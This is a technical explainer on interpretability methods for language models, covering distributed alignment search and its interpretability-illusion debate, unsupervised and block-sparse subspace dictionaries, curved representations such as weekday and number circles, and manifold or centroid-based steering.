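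1. Run the language model on both prompts and store the activations $\mathbf{h}_b$ and $\mathbf{h}_s$ at a chosen layer and token position.
2. Multiply both by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates or reflects the space without changing any distances.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation.
4. Multiply the result by $R^\top$, which undoes the rotation, and let the model run on from there.
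5. Compute the loss, which is usually cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the causal model's answer, here "John".
6. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the loss over many pairs. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

The first $k$ rows of the trained $R$ span the subspace. In the two-neuron example, an $R$ with rows $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ would turn $\mathbf{h}$ into $(a, b)$. Training can also include pairs in which the variable has the same value, to train the patch not to change the answer for those pairs. Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on held-out pairs.

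When a causal model has several variables, each variable gets its own block of rotated coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a leftover block for activity that doesn't matter for the behaviour. Researchers must choose the layer, the token position and the subspace's size $k$. Boundless DAS, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues presented in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), removes the search over $k$. It learns a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each rotated coordinate, so gradient descent sets the subspace's size along with its angle. Other variants replace the rotation with a non-linear alignment map, which makes the search far less constrained.

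In the original experiments, DAS found perfect alignments for two yes-or-no variables: whether two things are equal, and whether one word entails another. Further analysis split the entailment subspace into representations of the individual words, but could not split the equality subspace in the same way. A subspace that aligns perfectly with a variable may therefore still be made of smaller variables that the causal model left out.

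Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, used DAS to test whether models process grammar in the same way across languages. They trained one-dimensional subspaces in the residual streams of four models on pairs such as "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are", then applied each subspace to the same construction in other languages. The study covered fifteen languages and three constructions. The subspaces transferred significantly better to other languages than to unrelated constructions or to arbitrary labels, such as "dog" after "the man" and "run" after "the men". They also transferred better between languages with similar syntax. Transfer across languages is stronger evidence that a subspace encodes grammar than success on more English sentences, because a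 direction that had only picked up English words would not be expected to control Italian verbs.

### Subspaces from activations alone

DAS can only find variables that someone has thought of. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) proposes neighbor distance minimization (NDM), which divides the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces without labels or a causal model.

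NDM relies on the idea that many features are mutually exclusive. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "under". Huang and Hahn treat a group of mutually exclusive features as the possible values of one variable, and expect each group to have its own subspace in the model. Superposition within a group causes little interference, because its features never occur together.

Suppose a three-dimensional space has one group of three features in the x-y plane and another group of two along the z axis. Every activation is the sum of one feature from each group. If we look only at the x-y plane, the activations fall on three lines, so each has close neighbours. If we wrongly pair x with z, features from different groups mix and the points spread out over the plane, which puts neighbours further apart. NDM therefore looks for the rotation that brings nearest neighbours closest together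 within the subspaces:

$$\min_{R}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \min_{m \neq n}\ \big\lVert \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{(s)}_n - \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{(s)}_m \big\rVert \qquad \text{with } R^\top R = I$$

Here $N$ is the number of activations, $S$ the number of subspaces, and $\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{(s)}_n$ the part of the rotated activation $R\mathbf{h}_n$ in subspace $s$. To set the sizes, NDM starts with subspaces of equal size, 32 dimensions each in GPT-2. During training it estimates the mutual information between each pair, which measures how much an activation's position in one subspace reveals about its position in the other. It merges pairs whose mutual information is above a threshold and continues training until no such pairs remain.

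In GPT-2 small, the subspaces were often interpretable. For one occurrence of the token "a", four subspaces of the same layer encoded the current token, the previous token ("under"), the position in the text (about 118) and the topic (licences and permission). Huang and Hahn identified what each subspace encoded by searching for other inputs with a similar activation in that subspace.

They also tested the subspaces against two known GPT-2 circuits. Four tests used indirect object identification, and the fifth used prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should prefer endings above 32. Each test changed one piece of information, such as the starting year, and patched one subspace at a time. If subspaces correspond to variables, one subspace should account for nearly all the effect. For the starting year, patching one of the 13 subspaces lowered the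 probability of a valid ending by about 30 percentage points. The next largest effect was about 5 points, and the others were below 2.

They summarised such results with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 when one subspace has the entire effect. A partition with one huge subspace would score well trivially, so they also computed the coefficient after dividing each effect by the subspace's dimension and by its variance. NDM averaged 0.71 over all tests and versions, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and 0.21 for a random rotation.

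Huang and Hahn used these same tests to choose the best of 24 training configurations, so its score of 0.71 is probably somewhat optimistic. The choice doesn't explain the whole advantage, though, since 22 of the 24 scored above 0.56. On the raw effects, the SAE clusters concentrated the information more than NDM did in two of the five tests, both about what the model stores at the last token.

For larger models without a known circuit, Huang and Hahn set up a conflict between stored knowledge and the prompt. The prompt states that "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature" and later ends with "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". A model can answer "Physics" from memory or copy "Literature" from the prompt. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the copied answer about 60% of the time. In one set of source prompts, Huang and Hahn replaced both mentions of the name with an invented one, so the model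 had no stored knowledge to recall. In the other set, they replaced only the first mention, which disrupts the copying.

Patching a 256-dimensional subspace from the first kind of source made the model copy 100% of the time. Patching the same subspace from the second kind did not change how often the model answered from memory. A different subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected copying but not memory. Gemma-2-2B had similarly specialised subspaces. The patches covered every token position at once, so they separate the two influences but don't show the steps by which either affects the answer.

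NDM's subspaces are also coarse. A yes-or-no variable needs only one dimension, but the smallest possible subspace in the GPT-2 experiments had 32, so one subspace may contain several small variables.

### Dictionaries of subspaces

Another approach keeps the SAE's large dictionary but makes each entry a subspace. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from a modified version of the superposition picture:

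$$\mathbf{h} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} V_i\,\mathbf{z}_i + \boldsymbol{\xi}$$

Each feature $i$ now has a matrix $V_i$, whose $d_i$ columns span its subspace, and a list of coordinates $\mathbf{z}_i$ instead of a single strength. The last term is noise. As before, only a few features are active on any input.

They prove that an ordinary SAE can need very many dictionary entries to represent one such feature. Suppose the feature's values form a circle of radius 1 and only one entry may be active at a time. If the reconstruction error must stay below 0.1, each entry can cover only the points within about 5.7° of its direction, so the circle needs 32 entries. A sphere in three dimensions needs at least 399, and its four-dimensional equivalent needs at least 4,698. The number grows exponentially, by a factor of more than ten with each extra dimension.

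This only happens if the SAE uses fewer active entries for the feature than the feature has dimensions. If two entries can be active together, with positive or negative strengths, two perpendicular directions represent every point on the circle exactly. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that SAE training still favours the larger dictionary. A standard SAE penalises the sum of its entries' activations. For a point on the circle halfway between two perpendicular directions, this sum is 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 when the SAE uses both, but only 1 when it has a dedicated entry for that point. They prove that a continuous path leads from the two-direction solution to solutions with a lower loss and more entries. This is a cause of feature splitting that a bigger dictionary would make worse. The proof covers SAEs with this penalty, but in their toy experiments, SAEs that instead limit the number of active entries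 also split circles and spheres into many pieces.

Their alternative, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), gives each entry a block of several directions. On each input it keeps only the most active blocks and sets the others to zero. A penalty discourages a block from using more dimensions than it needs. If a block has at least as many directions as a feature has dimensions, the best solution represents that feature with one block. On GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, SASA reduced feature splitting and matched or beat standard SAEs with about half the training data.

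Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, describe a similar family of methods from Goodfire, trained on vision models. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, individual neurons and SAE features each respond to curves at certain angles, while one block responds smoothly as a curve rotates through all of them. In DINOv3, a more recent vision model, they gave each of 32,000 blocks 16 dimensions and found that a block usually used between two and four of them effectively.

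Fel and colleagues conclude that most concepts in vision models have several dimensions. The blocks could have used far more dimensions than they did, which suggests the low counts reflect the data. But a method that allows 16 dimensions per concept also puts little pressure on blocks to use exactly one, and images may differ from language in this respect. As with ordinary SAEs, good reconstruction doesn't show that the model uses a block as a unit.

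### How a patch can create its own effect

DAS tests how patching a subspace affects the output, but it also trains the subspace to produce the desired effect, so it can find one that plays no part in the model's normal computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain how this happens in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. For a patch to work, the source and base must differ along the patched direction, and moving along that direction must change the output. A direction can meet these two conditions by combining two unrelated components. The disconnected component varies with the input but doesn't affect later layers. The dormant component can affect later layers but stays constant on normal inputs.

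A two-neuron network shows the problem. Neuron 1 holds $\sqrt{2}\,x$, where $x$ is the input, and neuron 2 is always 0. The output is $y = \sqrt{2}\,h_2$, so it is always 0. Let the base be $x = 0$, with activation $(0, 0)$, and the source $x = 1$, with activation $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$. Patching neuron 1, neuron 2 or both leaves the output at 0. Patching along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives the activation $(1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{2})$ and an output of 1. The patch makes the output depend on $x$, although it does not in the unpatched network. This happens because the patch takes the difference in activation from neuron 1, which is disconnected from the output, and adds half of it to neuron 2, which is normally dormant.

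Makelov and colleagues' toy network has three hidden neurons with values $(x, 0, x)$ and the output $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third neuron carries the input to the output. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching that neuron changes the output to 5. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives the activation $(3, 2, 1)$ and also outputs 5, even though it leaves the third neuron unchanged. Interchange accuracy is therefore the same for both directions.

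They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. The layer-8 MLP has 3,072 neurons, but its output matrix has only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on anything later. They trained one DAS direction in the neuron space and another in the residual stream after the same layer, then repeated each patch with only the part of the direction that later components read. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model prefers the other name.

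| Location | Whole activation | DAS direction | The part that later components read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the layer-8 MLP | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the residual-stream direction's. Patching the whole MLP slightly helps the correct answer. The test sentences used new names and templates, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result. Makelov and colleagues also found an even stronger direction of this kind after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and advise researchers to search in the residual stream instead.

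### The reply from the developers of DAS

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". Its first argument is that the test would also classify the correct direction in the toy network as an illusion. Everyone agrees that the correct direction is the third neuron, $(0, 0, 1)$. This is the sum of $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which doesn't affect the output, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, which does. Patching the full direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching only the second part changes it to 1.8.

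That calculation leaves the second part at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, and the patch then changes the output all the way to 5. But the supposedly illusory direction also reaches 5 after rescaling, because the toy output depends on only one direction and both parts point along it after rescaling. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output matrix responds to 768 directions.

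Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels depend on the choice of axes, since rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction take over the role of the third neuron. They argue that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, and that separate components seem to do separate jobs.

The two groups also disagree about the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of trials, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find anything. Accuracy was around 85% in their earlier work on Alpaca, a Stanford language model. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 46.7% effect is large for one component, since three like it would reverse the answer. They also report illusory directions for factual recall, but they trained each one on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction need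 only produce the one answer it was trained on, which seems right.

When Wu and colleagues reran DAS on GPT-2, they got almost the same results, with about 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. So both groups agree on where DAS finds the name's position. Wu and colleagues add that clear cases of dormant directions would be interesting evidence of "latent causal structure". That may be true, but a pathway that is active only when an experimenter intervenes doesn't explain how the model reaches its usual answers.

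### Comparing a subspace with the whole activation

The problem also occurs in the residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared patching along DAS directions with patching the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. If we split an activation into perpendicular directions, the effect of patching the whole is, to a first approximation, the sum of the effects of patching each direction separately. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the others moves the output the opposite way. In the two-neuron network, patching along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ has an effect of 1, patching along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ has an effect of −1, and patching both neurons has an effect of 0.

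For a single pair of inputs, let $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let $\mathbf{w}$ be the direction in which the output increases fastest. To the same approximation, the largest effect of any one direction is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbf{w}^\top\boldsymbol{\Delta} + \lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert\,\lVert\boldsymbol{\Delta}\rVert\big)$$

while the whole activation has the effect $\mathbf{w}^\top\boldsymbol{\Delta}$. The best direction lies halfway between $\mathbf{w}$ and $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$, and it beats the whole unless the two already point the same way. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding a larger effect, so DAS moves towards this halfway direction.

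Across six models with up to a billion parameters, patching DAS directions in the residual stream had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, patching the DAS direction changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the whole activation's effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. Much of the excess came from later heads attending more to the patched position than they normally would. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful has a larger effect than the whole activation, at 140.7% compared with 123.6%.

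However, an excess doesn't prove that a subspace is spurious. Suppose later layers in the first example of this section compute $a - b$, which equals $\sqrt{2}\,h_2$. The output is 0 for both the base and the source, so patching the whole activation has no effect, while patching along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the output to 1. The activations and outputs are the same as in the network that ignores $x$, but here the patch has changed a real variable, $a$, whose effect $b$ normally cancels. The two networks differ only on other inputs. The input $a = 1$, $b = 0$ produces the patched activation in this network, but no input produces it in the network that ignores $x$.

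Researchers therefore need evidence that the model relies on the subspace when nobody intervenes. Makelov and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the heads known to signal the name's position write to the residual-stream direction. That direction's cosine similarity with the direction that most affects the name-copying heads' attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

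## Curves and regions in activation space

A flat subspace can contain every value of a concept without showing how the values relate. For example, the plane that contains the days of the week does not itself show that they form a ring. Researchers call a smooth curve or surface like this ring a manifold, and some now propose using manifolds as the units of explanation instead of the flat spaces around them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call the term partly convention and partly hope, because nobody has established that real representations meet the mathematical definition.

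### Three claims about shape

A concept can fill several dimensions without its values lying on a curve. Positions on a table top, for example, take two numbers to specify but fill a flat rectangle. Even when the values do lie on a curve, a flat subspace may still isolate the concept. A circle lies in a plane, so an experimenter who patches the whole plane replaces the value on the circle without having to know that the circle exists. Discussions of curved representations often conflate three claims: that a concept fills several dimensions, that its values lie on a curve within them, and that no flat subspace can isolate it.

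There is good evidence of curves in language models. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that models represent the days of the week and the months on circles, and they intervened on the weekday circle by directly setting the model's position on it. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. According to a summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, they found that the models represent each number on a helix that winds at several frequencies, and add by combining helices. Even the simplest helix, with coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \theta)$, needs three dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes another curve, which Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to track how many characters a line of text already contains. This helps the model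 predict the next line break.

A flat subspace can still isolate a variable that is represented along a curve, and researchers have found such subspaces for days and months. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used a purely linear method, distributed alignment search (DAS), on Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "what month is six months after August?". Patching an 8-dimensional subspace just before the layer-18 MLP replaced the starting day or month, or the number to add, with an interchange intervention accuracy above 95%. Eight dimensions was the largest size they tried on those tasks, so the subspaces may contain more than the variable.

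The clearest example of a variable that no subspace can isolate comes from small recurrent networks, an older kind of model that reads a sequence step by step and keeps one running state. Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences of symbols. Geiger and colleagues explain that the direction of a vector in the state stores which symbol occurred, and its order of magnitude stores the symbol's position in the sequence.

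A two-symbol version shows the difficulty. Let A have the direction $(1, 0)$ and B the direction $(0, 1)$, and let the network add the first symbol at strength 1 and the second at strength 0.1:

| Sequence | State | First coordinate minus second |
|---|---|---|
| AA | (1.1, 0) | 1.1 |
| AB | (1, 0.1) | 0.9 |
| BA | (0.1, 1) | −0.9 |
| BB | (0, 1.1) | −1.1 |

The two coordinates always sum to 1.1, so all four states lie on one line. If the base is AA and the source is BB, changing only the second symbol should give AB. Patching along the line copies both symbols and gives BB, as does patching the whole plane. Patching at right angles to the line copies nothing, and patching in any other direction moves the state off the line. A non-linear rule can decode both symbols. The larger coordinate gives the first symbol, and subtracting 1 from that coordinate leaves a remainder that gives the second.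 This resembles peeling an onion, so these are called "onion" representations. They contain no smooth curve, so manifolds don't explain why flat subspaces fail here.

Geiger and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that nobody knew of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. They counted the weekday circle as multi-dimensional but linear. Kenneth Li and colleagues had reported in 2023 that a smaller GPT model, trained on games of Othello, represented the board non-linearly, but Neel Nanda and colleagues cast doubt on this possible exception by finding a linear representation. They asked which squares held the current player's pieces, instead of which held black's. A representation can therefore look non-linear because the researcher chose the wrong variable.

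The statement by Geiger and colleagues is weaker evidence for linearity than it appears, because the studies they list assumed that linear maps would be enough. Unrestricted non-linear maps don't easily solve this problem, because they can fit any variable. The 2026 work on curves in language models isn't a counterexample to linearity, because in each case the researchers began with a flat subspace and then described a curve inside it.

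### Moving along a curve

If an experimenter patches the weekday plane with a value from another prompt, the new value is already on the circle, so the circle's shape makes no difference. The shape matters when the experimenter chooses a value that didn't come from a prompt, such as a point halfway between Monday and Thursday. This happens in steering, where researchers usually move an activation along a straight line.

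If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0°, Thursday is at about 154°. Tuesday or Wednesday is the nearest day for two-thirds of the arc from Monday to Thursday, but for only 29% of the straight line between them. On that part of the line, the distance from the centre is between 0.22 and 0.36, so a later layer that reads the angle would get a weak signal that moves quickly past the two middle days.

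Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, which gave one centroid per day, and fitted a smooth curve through the centroids in a 64-dimensional subspace. They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points between two centroids $\mathbf{h}_0$ and $\mathbf{h}_1$. The straight and curved routes are

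$$\pi_{\text{line}}(t) = (1-t)\,\mathbf{h}_0 + t\,\mathbf{h}_1$$

$$\pi_{\text{curve}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1, $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the endpoints' positions measured along the curve, and $s$ turns such a position back into an activation.

The curved route moved probability steadily from each day to its neighbour, while the straight route made it jump between non-adjacent days, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. In the weekday example in Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, some of the tokens the model predicted along the straight route weren't days.

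To measure this, they also fitted a curve through the model's ordinary output distributions. They defined the distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$ as $-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$, which is zero when they are identical. They then added up the distance from each steered output to the nearest point on this output curve, so a lower total means more natural outputs. They also ran the experiment in reverse. They searched for activations that would produce a given path along the output curve, and scored how closely those activations followed the activation curve, with 1 being a perfect match.

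| Concept | Unnatural output, curved route | Unnatural output, straight route | Match of path found from outputs | Match of straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, the curved route was about 2.8 times better. Both routes end at the same centroid, so they are equally good at turning Monday into Thursday, and the curve's advantage comes entirely from the points in between. That advantage is partly built in, because the curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, where natural outputs are expected. Bhalla and colleagues also got smooth changes for concepts such as temperature and colour by moving in short straight steps between neighbouring centroids. These results are good evidence for staying close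 to activations the model normally produces, but weaker evidence that the exact curve between centroids matters.

The backwards experiment is less open to this objection because its targets were chosen from outputs alone, although the search covered only 32 dimensions of the subspace used to fit the curve. A two-dimensional test by Wurgaft and colleagues also helps address the objection. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and prompted the model with a random walk over it, so the model had to infer the layout from the prompt. They then fitted a surface to the activations. Moving along one coordinate of the surface shifted the predicted position vertically and left the horizontal position almost unchanged, and moving along the other did the reverse. If the surface is curved, there may be no single direction in activation space that does this.

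Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that positions measured along a manifold are the right units for causal analysis, but their experiments cover a narrow set of cases. The answers were themselves values of the concept, and the researchers knew the order of those values before fitting anything. The interventions controlled the output directly and did not test intermediate steps of an algorithm. The researchers also say that nobody knows whether refusal or sycophancy has this kind of geometry.

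### Circles inside an addition

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B seems to answer "six months after August" by converting August to 8, computing 8 + 6 = 14, and then turning 14 into February. They also found that it doesn't answer "three days after Friday" by rotating three steps around the weekday circle. The model combines the day and the number at the last token, in layer 18. The weekday circle is present at the token that names the day, but it doesn't appear reliably at the last token until layers 22–25, well after layer 18.

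To test the middle step, they trained DAS subspaces for the result of each task and patched between tasks. Copying the layer-18 result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", and across such patches its accuracy was about as high as on ordinary month questions. Copying from a month question into a sum produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of trials, and never produced a month. When the model had answered the month question wrongly, the same patch still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so the error often came from converting the sum back into a month.

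Circles still carry out the addition, but they are circles for numbers. As Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains, each circle stores the remainder after division by its period. The number 17 is at position 1 on the circle of period 2, position 2 on the circle of period 5, and position 7 on the circle of period 10. To add 6 and 8, the model works on each circle separately:

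- With period 2, 0 + 0 gives 0.
- With period 5, 1 + 3 gives 4.
- With period 10, 6 + 8 gives 14, which leaves 4.

These positions, together with those on larger circles, identify 14. Feucht and colleagues found circles of period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 by training linear read-outs on ordinary sums. *Algorithms in a real LLM* reports an independent reproduction of these read-outs.

They traced the computation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer-18 MLP. The neurons form separate clusters, and each cluster fires with one period and writes to the circle of the same period. Setting all 28 to zero cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. Setting the rest of that MLP to zero instead left accuracy at 86%. We can therefore identify the components by listing neurons, and use the circles to explain what each cluster contributes.

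The direct test of the circles is less convincing. Feucht and colleagues rotated each circle to the angle for a new sum, and the answers to all four tasks changed as predicted. But they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their usual radius, far from any activation the model normally produces, so Goodfire calls the account compelling but incomplete. The patches between tasks don't have this weakness because they copy values from real prompts. However, they test a whole subspace rather than the circles within it.

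### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

These studies began with concepts whose values the researchers already knew. Bhalla and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which need no such list, also recover curves. They distinguish three outcomes, which the weekday circle can illustrate:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of dictionary entries spans the plane of the circle, and the whole group is active for every day.
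- **Shattering:** each entry responds to one stretch of the circle, such as Tuesday, and hardly any are active together.
- **Dilution:** many entries respond to overlapping stretches, several are active for each day, and no small group accounts for the circle.

An SAE can rebuild activations accurately in all three cases, so reconstruction error can't tell them apart.

For a controlled test, they built 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and placed each at a random angle in a 128-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. They trained SAEs with 512 entries and varied how many could be active at once. The SAEs shattered the shapes when very few entries could be active and diluted them when many could. The capture score peaked at around four active entries. Four entries can capture the shapes only partially,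 because each shape needs between one and four dimensions, and four shapes together need ten or eleven on average.

They then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution, meaning that an SAE needed far more entries than a curve had dimensions to rebuild the curve as well as it could. For the curve of calendar years, most SAEs had some entries that tracked the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that tracked the decade. In a temperature example from Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an entry labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve, and an entry for extreme heat is active at the other. Both labels are accurate, but they don't show that the entries belong to a single scale.

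Dilution also explains some of the disagreement between dictionaries, because two dictionaries can divide the same curve at different places. Bhalla and colleagues found little agreement when they compared SAEs entry by entry, but strong agreement when they compared how the SAEs arranged the points on a known curve.

If the pieces belong together, it should be possible to regroup them after training. Bhalla and colleagues recorded which entries were active on each input and fitted an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets:

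$$\log p(\mathbf{s}) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j$$

$s_i$ is 1 if entry $i$ is active and −1 if not. The term $h_i$ accounts for how often the entry is active overall. After allowing for all the other entries, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two entries tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other. Captured shapes give positive couplings within a group, shattered ones negative, and diluted ones a mixture. A clustering algorithm then looks for groups with strong couplings of either sign.

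On Llama, this recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate groups. It also found a curve that nobody had proposed, for the degree of uncertainty or measurement error in scientific text. Grouping entries by how similar their directions were worked badly, which makes sense because entries for opposite sides of a circle point in different directions. But the comparison of grouping methods used only three entries for each of three concepts. Bhalla and colleagues call the procedure a workaround, because entries that respond to several concepts blur the groups. Block-sparse dictionaries, which give each entry several directions from the start, are a more direct way to achieve capture.

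### Regions with their own directions

Another way to represent a curved shape is to cover it with small flat patches. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, do this with a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s. It divides activation space into $K$ regions and describes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ in region $k$ as

$$\mathbf{x} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_k + W_k\,\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

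The centroid $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$ is the centre of the region. The columns of $W_k$ are the main directions in which activations vary around that centre, $\mathbf{z}$ gives the position along them, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is noise. Rotating the columns of $W_k$ within the subspace they span leaves the model unchanged, so the centroid and the local subspace are meaningful, but no single column is.

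Each region is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with covariance $C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$, where $\Psi$ holds the noise variances. The probability that an activation belongs to region $k$ is

$$R_k(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\pi_k\,g_k(\mathbf{x})}{\pi_1\,g_1(\mathbf{x}) + \dots + \pi_K\,g_K(\mathbf{x})}$$

where $\pi_k$ is how common the region is and $g_k(\mathbf{x})$ is the height of its bell-shaped distribution at $\mathbf{x}$. This can differ from choosing the nearest centroid. Suppose two equally common regions have centroids $(0, 0)$ and $(5, 0)$ and a noise variance of 0.1. One varies horizontally, with $W_1 = (3, 0)^\top$, and the other vertically, with $W_2 = (0, 3)^\top$. The activation $(4, 0)$ is closer to the second centroid, but it belongs to the first region with a probability of about 98%, because that region stretches in its direction.

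Shafran and colleagues trained 12 of these mixtures without labels, on two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten local directions per region, and was trained on 100 million activations. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", and others covered a topic such as film genres. Adding regions made most of them narrow in Gemma, but in Llama most stayed broad even at 32,000. Broad topics often spanned several neighbouring regions. For example, happiness and surprise had separate regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions.

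The two parts of the equation allow two interventions. An experimenter can move an activation part of the way to a centroid, or add an offset in the local subspace:

$$f_{\mu}(\mathbf{x}) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_k \qquad\qquad f_{W}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} + W_k\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and $\mathbf{v}$ sets the direction and size of the offset. In the "National" region, the centroid made the model favour words such as "Association" and "Museum". One local direction made it favour "League" and "Hockey", and another made it favour "Commission" and "Congress".

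Shafran and colleagues used two tasks from an existing benchmark to test whether these parts can isolate a causal variable. One task concerns facts such as a city's country, and the other the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. A mask trained with labels selected which parts of the MFA or SAE to patch. The masking column shows the same technique applied directly to the activation's coordinates. Scores are percentages.

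| Model and variable | SAE | MFA | Masking | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
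| Llama, answer position | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA outscored the SAEs in every comparison and came close to DAS on the facts, but not on answer position. Part of its lead over the SAEs may come from the training data, since Shafran and colleagues trained the mixtures for this test on the benchmark's own examples, while the benchmark's SAEs were trained on general text. When they restricted MFA to centroids on Gemma, the scores for facts hardly changed, but the score for answer position fell from 80% to 39%, because a city's continent depends largely on which region its activation falls in, while answer position depends on variation within a region.

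The steering experiments tested whether each method could move the model's continuation of "I think that" towards randomly chosen concepts, with 250 concepts per method. A language model rated the completions for fluency and for how well they matched the concept. The median score for MFA centroids was roughly double that for SAE features on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, with a weaker result at layer 8. Steering with an SAE feature pushes the activation along a direction by a chosen amount, which can overshoot, while moving towards a centroid leads to a typical activation for the topic. The curved route had the same advantage over the straight line, but moving towards a centroid achieves it without a curve.

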